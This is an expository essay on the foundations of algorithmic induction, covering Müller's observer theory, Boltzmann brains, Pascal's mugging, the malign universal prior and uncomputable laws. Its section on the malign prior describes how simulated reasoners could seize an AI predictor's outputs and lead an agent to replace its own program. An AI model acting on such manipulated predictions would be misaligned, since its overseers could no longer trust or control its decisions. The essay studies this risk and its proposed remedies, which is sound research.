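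The theorem is weaker than this account requires. For a law of 10 bits, it guarantees only a 1/1,024 chance that experiences converge to that law. For known physics, even on Hutter's lower estimate of about 2,000 bytes, the guaranteed chance is only 2^−16,000. These are lower bounds, so the real chances could be larger, but Müller doesn't know whether experiences converge to *some* computable law with total probability 1. From that point on, he assumes that they do. The proof also doesn't require the computation to resemble a space with objects in it, so a machine that tosses coins and prints the results would count as an external world too.

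### Zombies, immortality and simulations

Since each observer has its own chances, nothing so far guarantees that two observers share a world. Suppose Alice sees another guinea pig, Bob, and in her world the probability that he will see the sun rise tomorrow is nearly 1. Bob's own chance of seeing it comes from his state alone. Müller proves that the two probabilities converge as Bob's state gets longer, provided that Bob survives forever, keeps receiving bits and never forgets anything. The proof applies Solomonoff's convergence result again, with Alice's world as the unknown source.

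When the two probabilities differ, Müller calls the Bob whom Alice sees a probabilistic zombie. Each state she sees him in still has an experience that goes with it, but from Bob's side those states were very unlikely to come next. Müller conjectures, with an informal argument but no proof, that this happens when Bob's state is much simpler than a description of Alice's laws together with Bob's place in her world. On Hutter's figures, the threshold would be about two kilobytes, far less than a person remembers.

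The theory also doesn't allow an observer's sequence of states to end. If a meteorite has a 99 per cent chance of killing Bob, Alice will probably see him die, but Bob must move to some next state, so the branches in which he dies don't affect what he sees. Müller suspects that Bob's survival with all his memories is an artefact of the postulates, which don't allow forgetting. If they did, Bob might lose most of his memory and start again.

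A more practical consequence concerns simulated minds. A closed simulation, one that receives no data from outside, is a program that already contributes to the universal prior whether or not anyone runs it. Müller concludes that running it brings no observer into existence, stopping it kills nobody, and even simulated torture adds nothing to anyone's chance of suffering. If outsiders interact with the simulation, however, their choices do affect those chances, so he advises that "to emulate responsibly, don't talk to your simulation". These are serious conclusions to rest on a postulate with so little independent support.

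Müller hopes to find that support in physics, where quantum theory would be the obvious test. He describes an observer whose memory sometimes slips back to its state before an experiment, so that she repeats the experiment until she retains a result. The results she retains can show correlations between distant measurements that no ordinary local mechanism produces, as quantum results do. But his postulates exclude such forgetting, and he admits to "a fair amount of speculation and handwaving". In the abstract of the 2019 text, Müller claims that the theory predicts these phenomena. In the version published in 2020, he says only that they might be understood as consequences of it. He doesn't yet have a theory that allows forgetting, and he thinks it will need observer states with more structure than strings of bits.

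### Should the world be emptier than it is?

A prior on one observer's data leaves it unclear why the world has so much in it. An endless string of zeros has a very short program, and the program for a nearly empty world isn't much longer. A rival prior puts the weights on whole worlds and then conditions on the world containing observers. That rules out the empty worlds, and the shortest laws that remain are just complex enough to produce an observer.

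Suppose that our laws take 100 bits to specify and that no law under 90 bits allows observers. The prior on data gives our laws a weight of 2^−100. The prior on worlds, once conditioned on the existence of observers, gives them roughly 2^−10, so the existence of our laws would favour the conditioned prior by a factor of roughly 2^90.

Most of that factor arises because one case conditions on observers and the other doesn't. Someone who uses the prior on data can also condition on the record being long and full of structure, as it would be for anyone able to raise the question. Describing a mind directly probably takes a long program, so the shortest program for such a record may well be a law under which minds develop, plus a locator. In that case, the two priors give much the same prediction for the next observation. The objection does count against Müller's explanation of why there is a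 lawful world at all, because his theorem starts from the empty state, and from there an endless run of zeros is far more likely than a life like ours.

The rival prior also has a difficulty, because nobody knows how complex a law must be to allow observers. Conway's Game of Life can support any computation, and 18 bits pick it out from the rules of its type, each of which is given by a table with 18 entries. If some computations are observers, then laws about a thousand times shorter than Hutter's lower estimate for known physics can contain them. A starting pattern from which observers develop would take additional bits, and no one knows how many. The claim that our laws are barely complex enough for observers is therefore still a guess.

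Two further facts are not strong evidence for the prior on worlds, because a prior on observations would also lead us to expect them. The first is that the laws of physics don't single out any observer's point of view. A law centred on one observer is usually longer than a neutral law plus a locator, and Hutter puts the locator at only 111 bits. The second is that an observer who studies the world finds a brain there that appears to contain a copy of their own mind. A program that extracts only what someone sees could read the light at a point in empty space, without any brain. But Müller's observer states include memories, and the shortest program for extracting those reads them from wherever the world already stores them, which is in the brain.

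### The cosmology of Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann brains are a harder test for both approaches. According to *A Note on Boltzmann Brains* (2015), they would outnumber ordinary observers if a state called de Sitter space lasted long enough. A universe whose expansion keeps accelerating approaches this state, which is nearly empty but has a small non-zero temperature. Because of that temperature, it fluctuates as a gas in equilibrium does, and over an endless future every arrangement of matter, including brains, appears again and again.

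Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones. *Out of equilibrium*, a 2011 paper on cosmological evolution, gives the usual argument that a fluctuation can reproduce someone's present experience by producing only one brain and enough surroundings to keep it working very briefly. The brain would then freeze and dry out, and its remains could last for a very long time.

Another argument does not depend on cosmology. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside, and by the second law of thermodynamics it tends to increase. But the microscopic laws (in classical physics, at least) are the same in both directions of time. If all one knows is that entropy is low now, those laws make it overwhelmingly likely that entropy was higher in the past and will be higher in the future. The present would then be the low point of a fluctuation in entropy,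 and the past that people remember would never have happened.

### Laws that undermine their own evidence

An agent that accepts this conclusion loses its reason for accepting it. It believes the laws because of records of experiments, and if it is a fluctuation, those experiments never happened. The argument goes back to the philosopher David Albert and is the subject of Sean Carroll's *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). Its proponents call the reasoning behind the Boltzmann brain hypothesis cognitively unstable.

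Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) argue in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* that the instability proves data about the present alone can't support a law, because a law relates the states of the world at different times. The agent must also assume that its records are reliable. If it does, it can infer the laws, but then it isn't a Boltzmann brain. Without that assumption, it has no grounds for believing the laws, and so none for thinking that it is a Boltzmann brain. They say this holds even though the laws could be true whatever anyone knows, because the question is what probability to assign, and that depends on what the agent is entitled to rely on.

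This defeats one argument for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis but leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Let A be "my records are reliable" and B "I am a Boltzmann brain". By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(A\mid B)}{P(B\mid A)}$$

Suppose the laws supported by reliable records make it very likely that the agent is a Boltzmann brain, so P(B|A) = 0.99, and a Boltzmann brain's records are almost always wrong, so P(A|B) = 0.01. Then P(A) can't exceed 1/99. An agent that also trusts its records has three beliefs that no probability distribution can satisfy together, so it must give one up. It can lower P(B|A) by rejecting the cosmology or by refusing to count observers equally. Wolpert and colleagues point out that P(A|B) might be higher than people assume, because a memory exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings and its entropy need not follow that of the universe.

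They also describe a stable version of the hypothesis. Suppose the universe fluctuated to its lowest entropy in the year 1000, with ruins, fossils and old manuscripts already in place. Entropy has risen ever since, so every experiment of the last thousand years took place and the evidence for the laws is sound. Only our beliefs about what happened before 1000 are false. The argument that the hypothesis undermines its own evidence therefore fails against this version.

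These hypotheses differ in the date at which they fix the entropy. Wolpert and colleagues model entropy as a random process that has no preferred date and has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time. Fixing a low value only at the present gives Boltzmann brains, while fixing it only at the Big Bang, an assumption known as the past hypothesis, gives the usual second law. They argue that a consistent Bayesian should use every value for which there is trusted evidence, and so should fix both. For some values, this rules out Boltzmann brains, but expected entropy still falls slightly in the very recent past, contrary to the second law.

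Evidence about the Big Bang consists of records too, and records depend on the second law. Footprints on a beach are evidence of a walker only because the sand was smooth beforehand, which is a low-entropy state. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that no one can use data to establish that records are reliable without assuming it somewhere. An embedded agent needs some trust in its own memory as part of its prior.

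They treat the year 1000 and the Big Bang as formally alike starting points, but a prior based on description length favors the Big Bang. The universe of the year 1000 contained light on its way from distant stars and layers of rock with matching fossils. Describing all this as an unexplained starting state would take an enormous number of bits, far more than describing a simple early state and a law that leads to the same result.

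### Müller's answer

Müller uses description length in a similar way, but for a single observer. In his example, Bob lives on a planet and is in state x. Elsewhere in his universe, 10^90 Boltzmann brains are in exactly the same state, and all of them are about to have a chaotic experience. If Bob counts copies, he should expect chaos with odds of 10^90 to 1. Müller replies that an observer is its state, so it is meaningless to ask which copy Bob "really" is. Bob can ask only which continuation of x is more probable, and that doesn't depend on the number of copies.

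Müller compares the continuations using the same fact that gave chance copies of a long memory almost no weight in a universe of random noise. A short program that reads out whatever observer states it finds would produce Bob's memories only by an extremely unlikely accident. A second program, which searches for a fluctuation that matches x, must contain a full description of x. He concludes that both have much less weight than a program that finds Bob on his planet, so the Boltzmann brains are probabilistic zombies. It would follow that cosmologists can't reject a theory for predicting too many of them.

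Müller's argument against the second program has a gap. The zombie conjecture applies to programs much longer than the shortest description of x, but this one need only be slightly longer. It could generate Bob's memories from the planet, as the ordinary program does, with extra instructions to find a matching fluctuation and continue from there. If those instructions took 100 bits, the odds would still favor the planet by about 10^30 to 1. But some universal machines have a very short code for them, and Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every machine. For a state of fixed length, his theory therefore doesn't strictly predict that Bob will keep seeing his planet.

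The postulates also assume that memory is reliable, which is much of what the Boltzmann brain argument calls into question. In Müller's theory, an observer's state consists by definition of the bits the observer received, in the order they came. A brain that forms all at once with a complete set of memories never passed through the earlier states, but Müller requires any program that tracks an observer to produce those states too. A version of the theory that allowed forgetting would not guarantee reliable memory.

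## How probable are laws that allow vastly larger worlds?

A prior based on description length gives an enormous world almost as much weight as a small one. Suppose the row of cells has a definite length, so any program that simulates it must specify the number of cells. Suppose also that the programming language uses 8 bits per character and ^ for powers, so 9^9 is the product of nine nines.

| Number of cells, as written | Value | Bits | Weight | Weight × value |
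|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 in 256 | 0.04 |
| 9^9 | 387,420,489 | 24 | 1 in 17 million | 23 |
| 9^9^9 | about 4 × 10^369,693,099 | 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 4 × 10^369,693,087 |

Each further "^9" adds 16 bits and so divides the weight by 65,536, while the number of cells grows by a far larger factor. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

Few numbers of that size have such a short name. The weights of all numbers can't add up to more than 1, so most numbers N must have a weight below 1/N. The trouble comes from the few huge numbers with short names, because their weights can be far above 1/N.

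These exceptions do no direct harm to an agent that only predicts, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1 and so contribute more than its own weight. An agent that acts also multiplies probabilities by values. If a world's value grows with its population, and there is one person per cell, the last column shows what each world adds to the agent's expected value. The sum does not converge, and the agent's choices depend on less and less probable laws that allow larger and larger worlds.

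### Pascal's Muggle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. His essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) examines a natural remedy. In its example, a poorly dressed stranger tells you that he comes from a universe whose laws give him vast computing power. He says he is running this world and many others as simulations, and that for five dollars he will save a googolplex of people in them. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100.

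If he had offered to save only a googol of people, the complexity of his story might have been enough to answer him. A full description of his universe and his mind would probably take more than 332 bits, and 2^−332 is about 10^−100. But to offset a googolplex of lives, the description would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, and specifying a googolplex adds few bits because a very short program can print it.

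The remedy is the leverage penalty, which Yudkowsky takes from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person decides the fate of X people, a random person in that world has about a 1 in X chance of being the one who decides. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event, and up to ten such events to settle a person's fate, which raises the chance to at most 100/X. The leverage penalty is closely related to the penalty for locating one observer among X, which also divides the weight by X.

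An agent with this penalty keeps its five dollars. The stranger then tears open the sky, and the agent still can't believe him. The strength of evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability of one in a googolplex to even odds takes

$$\log_2 10^{10^{100}} = 10^{100}\times\log_2 10\ \approx\ 3.3\times 10^{100}\ \text{bits}$$

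Yudkowsky's deliberately absurd upper limit on the evidence a brain could take in over a century is a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26), or about 3.3 × 10^26 bits. Overcoming odds of one in a googolplex would take about 10^74 times as many bits. In principle, a single bit of data could carry any amount of evidence, if it were improbable enough on every rival hypothesis. But the chance that the agent's neurons rearranged themselves by accident and produced the same experience is always far greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls an agent that no experience could convince a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter novels.

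In his second example, a colleague finds simple equations that exactly account for dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, and that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex of people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so we would have leverage over all of them. Because of the penalty, the agent rejects the equations whatever experiments show. Dividing the leverage among everyone alive improves the odds by a factor of perhaps ten trillion, which only reduces the exponent in the odds against the equations from 10^100 to 10^100 − 13.

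The agent could instead accept the equations and doubt its own place in history. It might be one of many later beings with false memories of an early Earth. But then it would lose its evidence for the equations, as in the Boltzmann brain argument.

Worlds no larger than ours don't appear to cause this difficulty. Suppose the universe we can reach could hold 10^80 centuries of life, and people on Earth account for about 10^11 of them. The penalty for being one of these people is then roughly 10^−68, or 226 bits, and a person gets more evidence than that by looking around a room.

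### Proposed repairs

One repair is to let the agent act on probabilities that it can't raise very far. If the torn sky is a billion times more probable when the stranger is honest, the probability of his claim rises from 1/X to 10^9/X. Multiplying by X lives gives an expected billion lives for five dollars, so the agent pays. X cancels out, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky is uneasy about an agent that hands over the money while almost certain that doing so does no good. In the physics example, the agent might build machines that rely on the new equations while predicting that the machines won't work.

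The leverage penalty also needs help to make the total finite. A 1/N chance of saving N lives adds 1 to the sum for every N, and there is no end to the numbers. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the complexity penalty:

$$\sum_N 2^{-K(N)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\cdot N=\sum_N 2^{-K(N)}\le 1$$

Here K(N) is the length of the shortest program for a world of N people. He pictures each world getting a weight based on the length of its program, which is then divided among everything in that world. In 2013 he knew of no better prior, but this prior does not make the dark-energy equations any more believable.

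He proposes that the agent handle this by sometimes rethinking its prior. Suppose the agent gave something a probability of 10^−100 and then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10^10. It should suspect that its prior was wrong, rather than simply move to 10^−90, because a reasoner with limited computing power doesn't know everything that follows from its own assumptions.

The stranger can reply that if evidence with a likelihood ratio of R would convince you, then by Bayes' theorem your present probability must be at least about 1/R. Even if R is 10^(10^26), multiplying 1/R by a googolplex of lives still gives an enormous expected number of lives saved, so you should pay now, before seeing any evidence. The stranger is right about any agent that obeys Bayes' theorem and values every life equally. If such evidence could persuade that agent, it can't ignore the stranger's word alone.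 Yudkowsky accepts the incoherence of revising his prior after seeing the evidence but not after merely imagining it. He admits that this rule is underspecified and calls the whole problem wide open.

Several readers thought the problem was in the agent's values. They argued that a prior should describe the world and shouldn't depend on the stakes. If there is an upper limit to how much any outcome can be worth, very improbable worlds can't dominate the expected value, and the agent can judge the dark-energy equations by their simplicity and their fit to the data. Valuing only the logarithm of the population wouldn't be enough, because a short program can also print a number whose logarithm is enormous. Hanson's counting argument doesn't involve values, so it partly defends the penalty. But Yudkowsky's other reason for adopting the penalty, that expected values would otherwise not converge,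 is open to the readers' objection.

### Reasoners in other worlds

Very large worlds may also distort an agent's predictions, and limiting values does not prevent this. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be malign, meaning that its predictions may largely come from reasoners in other worlds who want to manipulate whoever uses it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument, which has five premises.

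1. Very short programs can simulate worlds in which intelligent life evolves. For the Game of Life, Xu guesses about 16 bytes, made up of four to six for the rule, eight for a starting pattern, and about two for reading the output from some cell. A reasonable range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.
2. The universal prior depends on a program's length and ignores its running time, so life can take as long as it needs to evolve, spread and build computers.
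3. Some of the inhabitants discover that their laws are simple, which means that their world has weight in the prior. They work out which places a simple output rule would read, and take control of them.
4. They want influence in other worlds, where some agents make important decisions using the prior.
5. They work out what such an agent is observing and write it in those places. The program containing them then predicts the agent's data as well as the true laws do, until they choose to write something else.

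The true laws also predict the data, so the question is which has more weight. Call a program ordinary if it consists of laws and a rule that reads out some stream of data, with no manipulators involved. Let w be the weight that ordinary programs give to our agent's data. Let W be the total weight they give to all the streams that anyone uses, with this prior, to make an important decision. If the manipulators' world has weight 2^−c, and they divide it among those streams in the same proportions as the ordinary programs do, our agent's data receive

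$$2^{-c}\cdot\frac{w}{W}$$

from them. This is more than w whenever 2^−c is greater than W. Take c = 128 bits, which is Xu's 16 bytes. If W is 2^−200, the manipulators outweigh the true laws by a factor of 2^72. If W is 2^−100, the true laws win by a factor of 2^28.

The manipulators gain by ignoring data that nobody uses, whereas ordinary programs spread their weight over every place in the world, including pebbles and empty space. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language that favours a given group of manipulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these would save the manipulators 30 to 40 bits, too few to make up for the 128. But Xu also guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that someone is making an important decision with this particular version of the prior, which would make W extremely small.

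The larger guess is probably too high. A program could contain a definition of "important decision made with this prior" and search a simulated universe for data that meet it. It would involve no manipulators, so it would count towards W. On Hutter's higher estimate, known physics takes 20,000 bytes, which leaves 980,000 bytes of the megabyte for the definition. The argument therefore depends heavily on how short such a definition can be, which is unknown.

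If the manipulators have most of the weight, they control the agent's predictions when it matters. In *Some problems with making induction benign*, Jessica Taylor imagines people who give a predictor data from a sensor, ask what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought, and act on the answer long before the year is over. An agent that acts for itself could predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces its own program with a particular other program, and something horrible if it doesn't. It then replaces its program, and by the time the prediction fails, the new program controls the agent.

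Xu argues that a program needs no extra bits to predict correctly for a while and then deviate, because its inhabitants decide to deviate, just as people make decisions without any addition to the laws of physics.

John Wentworth objects, in a review of Xu's essay, that Solomonoff's convergence result still applies. Manipulators lose weight with every false prediction the agent can check, so enough data will get rid of them. This is true, but its bound on errors is loose. If the shortest program for the agent's data is 16,000 bits long, which is Hutter's lower estimate for physics alone, the bound allows about 11,000 wrong bits in expectation. Christiano answers that a single error is enough if it concerns an important decision and feedback comes too late.

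### Could they do it, and would they?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that the manipulators could find out what to write. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable world can calculate it or simulate an agent that uses it. The manipulators could at most simulate agents that use a computable substitute. To be similar enough to the universal prior, the substitute would have to run many programs, including the one that contains the manipulators. Their simulation would then contain a slower copy of their own world. When this copy reached the moment at which the substitute reads their output, that moment would already have passed in their own world, so they could no longer change what they had written.

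In addition, agents with limited time would prefer to replace the universal prior with one that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates whole galaxies before making any predictions is very slow. On this view, the universal prior is the only one the manipulators can influence, but they can't work out how they want to influence it, as they could for a practical prior.

One reply is that manipulation rarely requires a full simulation. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess what will impress it without simulating it. nostalgebraist responds that when an approximation contains an approximation of itself, which contains another, and so on, errors may build up and the result could be nothing like the ideal case. Neither side had a formal model that would settle this.

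The manipulators' motives are also uncertain. Running the simulations would take computing power that the manipulators could use for other things. Groups with opposing aims might cancel one another out, although Xu suggests that a hundred such groups could each act with a probability of 1 per cent and so get a hundredth of the influence. nostalgebraist points out that if everyone lives inside some program and wants to know which, would-be manipulators are also potential victims. If they all reason alike, they may all decide against manipulation. Xu considers a similar argument and thinks it fails if some worlds use the prior without noticing the danger.

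In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth says he now takes the argument more seriously, though with many reservations. Solomonoff induction does not favour worlds in which something is computing its predictions, even though anything that draws inferences about our universe is part of that universe. Wyeth thinks manipulators could exploit this kind of mistake.

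A comment on Wyeth's post suggests avoiding uncomputability by giving equal weight to all programs of some finite length N that run for at most T steps. Induction with this prior is computable and keeps a version of Solomonoff's guarantee, in which its total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any predictor within both limits by at most that predictor's complexity. Manipulators can still appear in this prior, but only if they evolve and make their predictions within T steps.

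### Penalising running time

The speed prior penalizes a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. With base-2 logarithms, a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps gets a weight of 2^−ℓ/t. If the manipulators' world ran for 10^60 steps before producing a useful prediction, its running time would add 199 bits to the penalty, more than Xu's estimate for its entire description.

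But the true laws may be slow to compute as well. Xu compares several programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person's immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The third may well be the shortest, because the early universe is simpler to describe than the Earth. A prior based only on length would then favour fundamental physics, but a penalty on running time favours the local simulation. An agent that uses the speed prior might therefore predict the typing well without giving much weight to the laws behind it.

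The speed prior may not exclude manipulation either. Evan Hubinger argues that a fast program might work by searching for a second program and then running it. Finding a fast second program can take longer than finding a slow one, so the quickest way to search and run may involve a second program that is slower than necessary. That program could use the extra time for purposes other than accurate prediction.

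### Removing the bridge

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on naturalized induction, thinks bridge hypotheses give manipulators much of their advantage. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explains that the true laws need a long, complicated bridge from quantum fields to the pixels of an agent's camera. The manipulators can write the same pixels into something easy to describe in their own physics, such as the spins of electrons. If this saves 100 bits, the simulation hypothesis becomes 2^100 times as probable relative to the true one, and the agent will be practically certain that it is in a simulation.

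Kosoy expects any sufficiently powerful agent to have the same problem if it favours simple hypotheses and states them in terms of its own observations. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi also argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

Kosoy's solution, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses that describe the world without reference to any observer. The agent searches the world for places where its own program is running, and expects to see the inputs that the program receives there. Because no hypothesis includes a bridge, the manipulators can't gain by offering a shorter one. Kosoy conjectures, but hasn't proved, that agents of this kind in the same universe would come to agree, so one wouldn't conclude that it was in a simulation while the others had no reason to think so.

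Christiano agrees that this removes one advantage, but the manipulators can still concentrate on important decisions. The agent could guard against this by pausing whenever its hypotheses disagree about something important. He points out that this safeguard fails if the manipulators' hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the description of the true laws can be at most about 30 bits longer than theirs. He also thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because an agent that relies on hypotheses containing reasoners much smarter than itself is making poor use of its computing power.

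Kosoy doesn't want to rule out simulations altogether. If the only explanation for the exact value of a physical constant were that simulators tend to choose it, she thinks an agent would have evidence about the origin of its laws and should be able to accept that evidence.

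## Can an agent come to believe that the laws are uncomputable?

A law is computable if some program can work out the next state of the world from the present one, or can work out the probabilities of the possible next states to any desired accuracy. All 256 tables for the row of cells are computable, and so is everything on Solomonoff's list.

The best-known task that no program can perform is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. One could then write a program D that asks H about D and does the opposite, running forever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs forever". Whichever answer H gives about D is wrong. A halting oracle is a device that answers all such questions correctly, so no computer could do its job. (A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult it, and escapes the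 contradiction by randomising.)

A world with uncomputable laws needn't look strange. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a universe with apparently random noise whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs stops, and 0 otherwise. The row of cells could work similarly, with one table in force at tick n if the nth program stops and another otherwise. No program can produce the whole of such an endless history, but a program can reproduce any finite stretch of it, if only by containing a copy.

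### Wei Dai's black box

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens contact Earth and report that some of our universe's fundamental laws are uncomputable. They sell sealed boxes that each answer one halting question an hour, and give us a free sample. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people want to buy a box, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the purchase. It reasons by UDASSA, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes the sample's correct answers to chance.

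Dai thinks that we would eventually believe the aliens, so the universal prior doesn't fully capture what we mean by induction. In a later post, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, he adds that an agent with this prior could never realise that the prior was wrong.

The AI wouldn't have to explain the box's record by chance, though. Suppose the tests cover the first million programs in some list, which would take 114 years at one question an hour. All the answers follow from the number of these programs that stop. A program that contains this number can run all million side by side until that many have stopped, and then report that the rest never will. The number takes only 20 bits, so the universal prior gives the whole record a probability of at least 2^−20, reduced by a constant factor for the rest of the program. A million coin flips would match the record with a probability of 2^−1,000,000.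 The AI would therefore conclude that the box works by some computable mechanism, and would soon expect it to be right nearly every time, while remaining certain that it was not an oracle.

Basing the prior on stronger machines, such as programs that can consult a halting oracle, doesn't solve the problem. The argument about H and D also shows that no program with a halting oracle can determine which programs *with a halting oracle* stop, so the new prior gives zero probability to a box that can. If the machines are given that box too, the same problem arises for programs that use it.

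Dai had earlier proposed going straight to set theory, a language that can express almost all of mathematics. If the language has n symbols, a description of length l adds n^−l to the weight of whatever it describes. A halting oracle has a short description in set theory, so it gets a reasonable weight. But a device that decides whether any statement of set theory is true gets zero weight, because Alfred Tarski proved that a language of this kind can't define truth for its own statements. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. Defining truth for set theory takes a richer language, defining truth for that language takes a richer one still, and so on. Logicians call this series of languages the Tarski hierarchy.

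Dai considers such a device very unlikely but not impossible. He leaves open whether induction can't be formalised, whether nobody has found the right formalism yet, or whether our intuition is mistaken.

### Berry's paradox

Four years later, Dai (2009) found a shorter argument, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Berry's paradox concerns phrases like "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words", which seems to define that number in twelve. For any prior P, Dai considers the smallest number x for which P(x) is less than 1/3^^^3. (3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.) If P has a short definition, then so does x, and a prior that gave high probability to everything with a short description would give x far more probability than P does. So P isn't such a prior, whichever P we choose.

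A defender of Solomonoff induction can reply that this description does not help compute x, so it is no reason for the universal prior to assign x a higher probability. Abram Demski asked whether the argument needed the assumption that only description length matters, and Dai gave a version that relies on dominance instead. The numbers in Dai's version grow extremely fast, but powers of ten are enough.

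For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let x_n be the smallest number not yet chosen for which P(x_n) is less than 10^−n. Define a second prior, P′, that gives each x_n a probability of 3^−n. These probabilities add up to 1/2, and P′ divides the other half among the remaining numbers in proportion to P. Then

$$\frac{P'(x_n)}{P(x_n)}\ >\ \left(\frac{10}{3}\right)^{n}$$

which grows without limit, so P doesn't dominate P′. Defining P′ takes a language at most one level above the one that defines P.

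No prior therefore dominates all the others. This is as much a problem for any replacement as for the universal prior, so stopping at any particular level, including computable hypotheses, needs a separate justification.

### The dominance theorem

Yudkowsky replied to Dai with an argument based on the universal prior's dominance over computable predictors. A person who thinks about halting oracles does so with a brain. If a program could reproduce that brain's predictions, the prior's mixture already includes them, so the mixture can't do much worse than the person in any universe. *Logical Induction* (2016) lists this guarantee among the main attractions of the universal prior.

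Let M be the universal prior and D any computable rule for assigning probabilities to the next bit. Then there is a number d such that, for every finite string x,

$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-(d+2)}\,D(x)$$

The proof uses data compression. A standard method turns D into a code in which each string x has a code word of at most 2 − log₂ D(x) bits, so strings that are likely under D get short code words. Let d be the length of a program that decodes these words. The decoder followed by the code word for x is a program of at most d + 2 − log₂ D(x) bits that writes x. Its weight is therefore at least 2^−(d+2) D(x), and M(x) is at least that large because it is a sum that includes this weight.

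Suppose the decoder for some person's way of predicting is 1,000 bits long, and surprise is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened. The agent's total surprise can exceed the person's by at most 1,002 bits, even after a billion observations. This bound holds regardless of where the observations x come from.

The theorem applies even to an orb in space that emits the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips will stop. Suppose someone works out the first two decimal digits, finds that they match the orb's, and announces that the orb is emitting Chaitin's constant. Two digits would match by chance 1 time in 100, so the agent is surprised by about 6.6 bits. But no computable method can keep predicting the digits better than chance, so the person soon has no advantage over an agent that gives each digit a probability of 1/10.

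The person may still find a use for the orb, because enough digits of the constant determine which short programs stop. The person can run all programs side by side, adding 2^−length for each one that stops, until the total reaches the value given by the digits. Any short program still running at that point will never stop. A program that searches for a proof of a conjecture stops only if a proof exists, so the person can predict theorems before mathematicians prove them.

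The agent can learn to do this too, because some program in the mixture treats the orb's digits as random but uses them to predict what mathematicians will prove. If that program keeps predicting better than the others, then by the theorem the agent can't forever dismiss the orb's success as a coincidence. In practice the orb may add little, because programs in the mixture have unlimited time to look for the proofs themselves. The benefit is clearer with two orbs that emit the same digits, because the agent can't foresee the first orb's digits but learns to predict the second's by copying them.

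### Does good prediction guarantee good decisions?

Dai asked what happens if the score is the number of correct guesses. Suppose an opponent with a halting oracle simulates the agent and always produces the bit that the agent considers less likely. The agent is wrong every time, whereas the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that the agent's probabilities would approach 50 per cent, so its total surprise would be only finitely greater than that of someone who treated the bits as coin flips. For example, giving the wrong bit a probability of 51 per cent adds about 0.03 bits more surprise than a coin flip would. If the theorem limits the total excess to 100 bits, this can happen only about 3,400 times. If "always guess 0" is treated as giving 0 a probability of 100 per cent, its surprise becomes infinite the first time a 1 appears.

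Yudkowsky thought only such a malicious opponent could make good predictions lead to endless bad bets, and he asked for a more natural case. Dai replied with a game based on the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number that any program of n bits can print before stopping, and it eventually grows faster than any computable function. In each round, the agent bets on the next bit of a sequence made up of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on. A bet on 1 pays 2^−100 whatever the next bit is, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise.

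A person who knows the sequence will almost always bet on 1, because the runs soon become so long that the tiny sure payments add up to far more than 1. The agent bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^−100. This happens at points that are easy to describe, such as when a run becomes exactly twice as long as the previous one. After the first few runs, no run ends at such a point. The agent loses 2^−100 on each of these bets, and over infinitely many runs its total loss grows without limit.

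The example shows that a bounded loss in prediction doesn't guarantee a bounded loss in bets. It doesn't show that another prior would be better, because the person wins only by starting with the right belief about the sequence, and for any prior there is some starting belief that happens to do better. The theorem also covers only computable rivals. Dai notes that someone who could add a halting oracle to their own brain might think uncomputable thoughts, and the theorem wouldn't limit how far that person could outperform the agent.

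### Maps or worlds?

These arguments depend on what the hypotheses are. If each program is only a method of prediction, an agent that leaves oracles out of its hypotheses has no opinion about whether they exist. Hutter's theory and UDASSA, however, treat programs as worlds that contain observers, so an agent that leaves out every world with an oracle is completely certain that ours has none.

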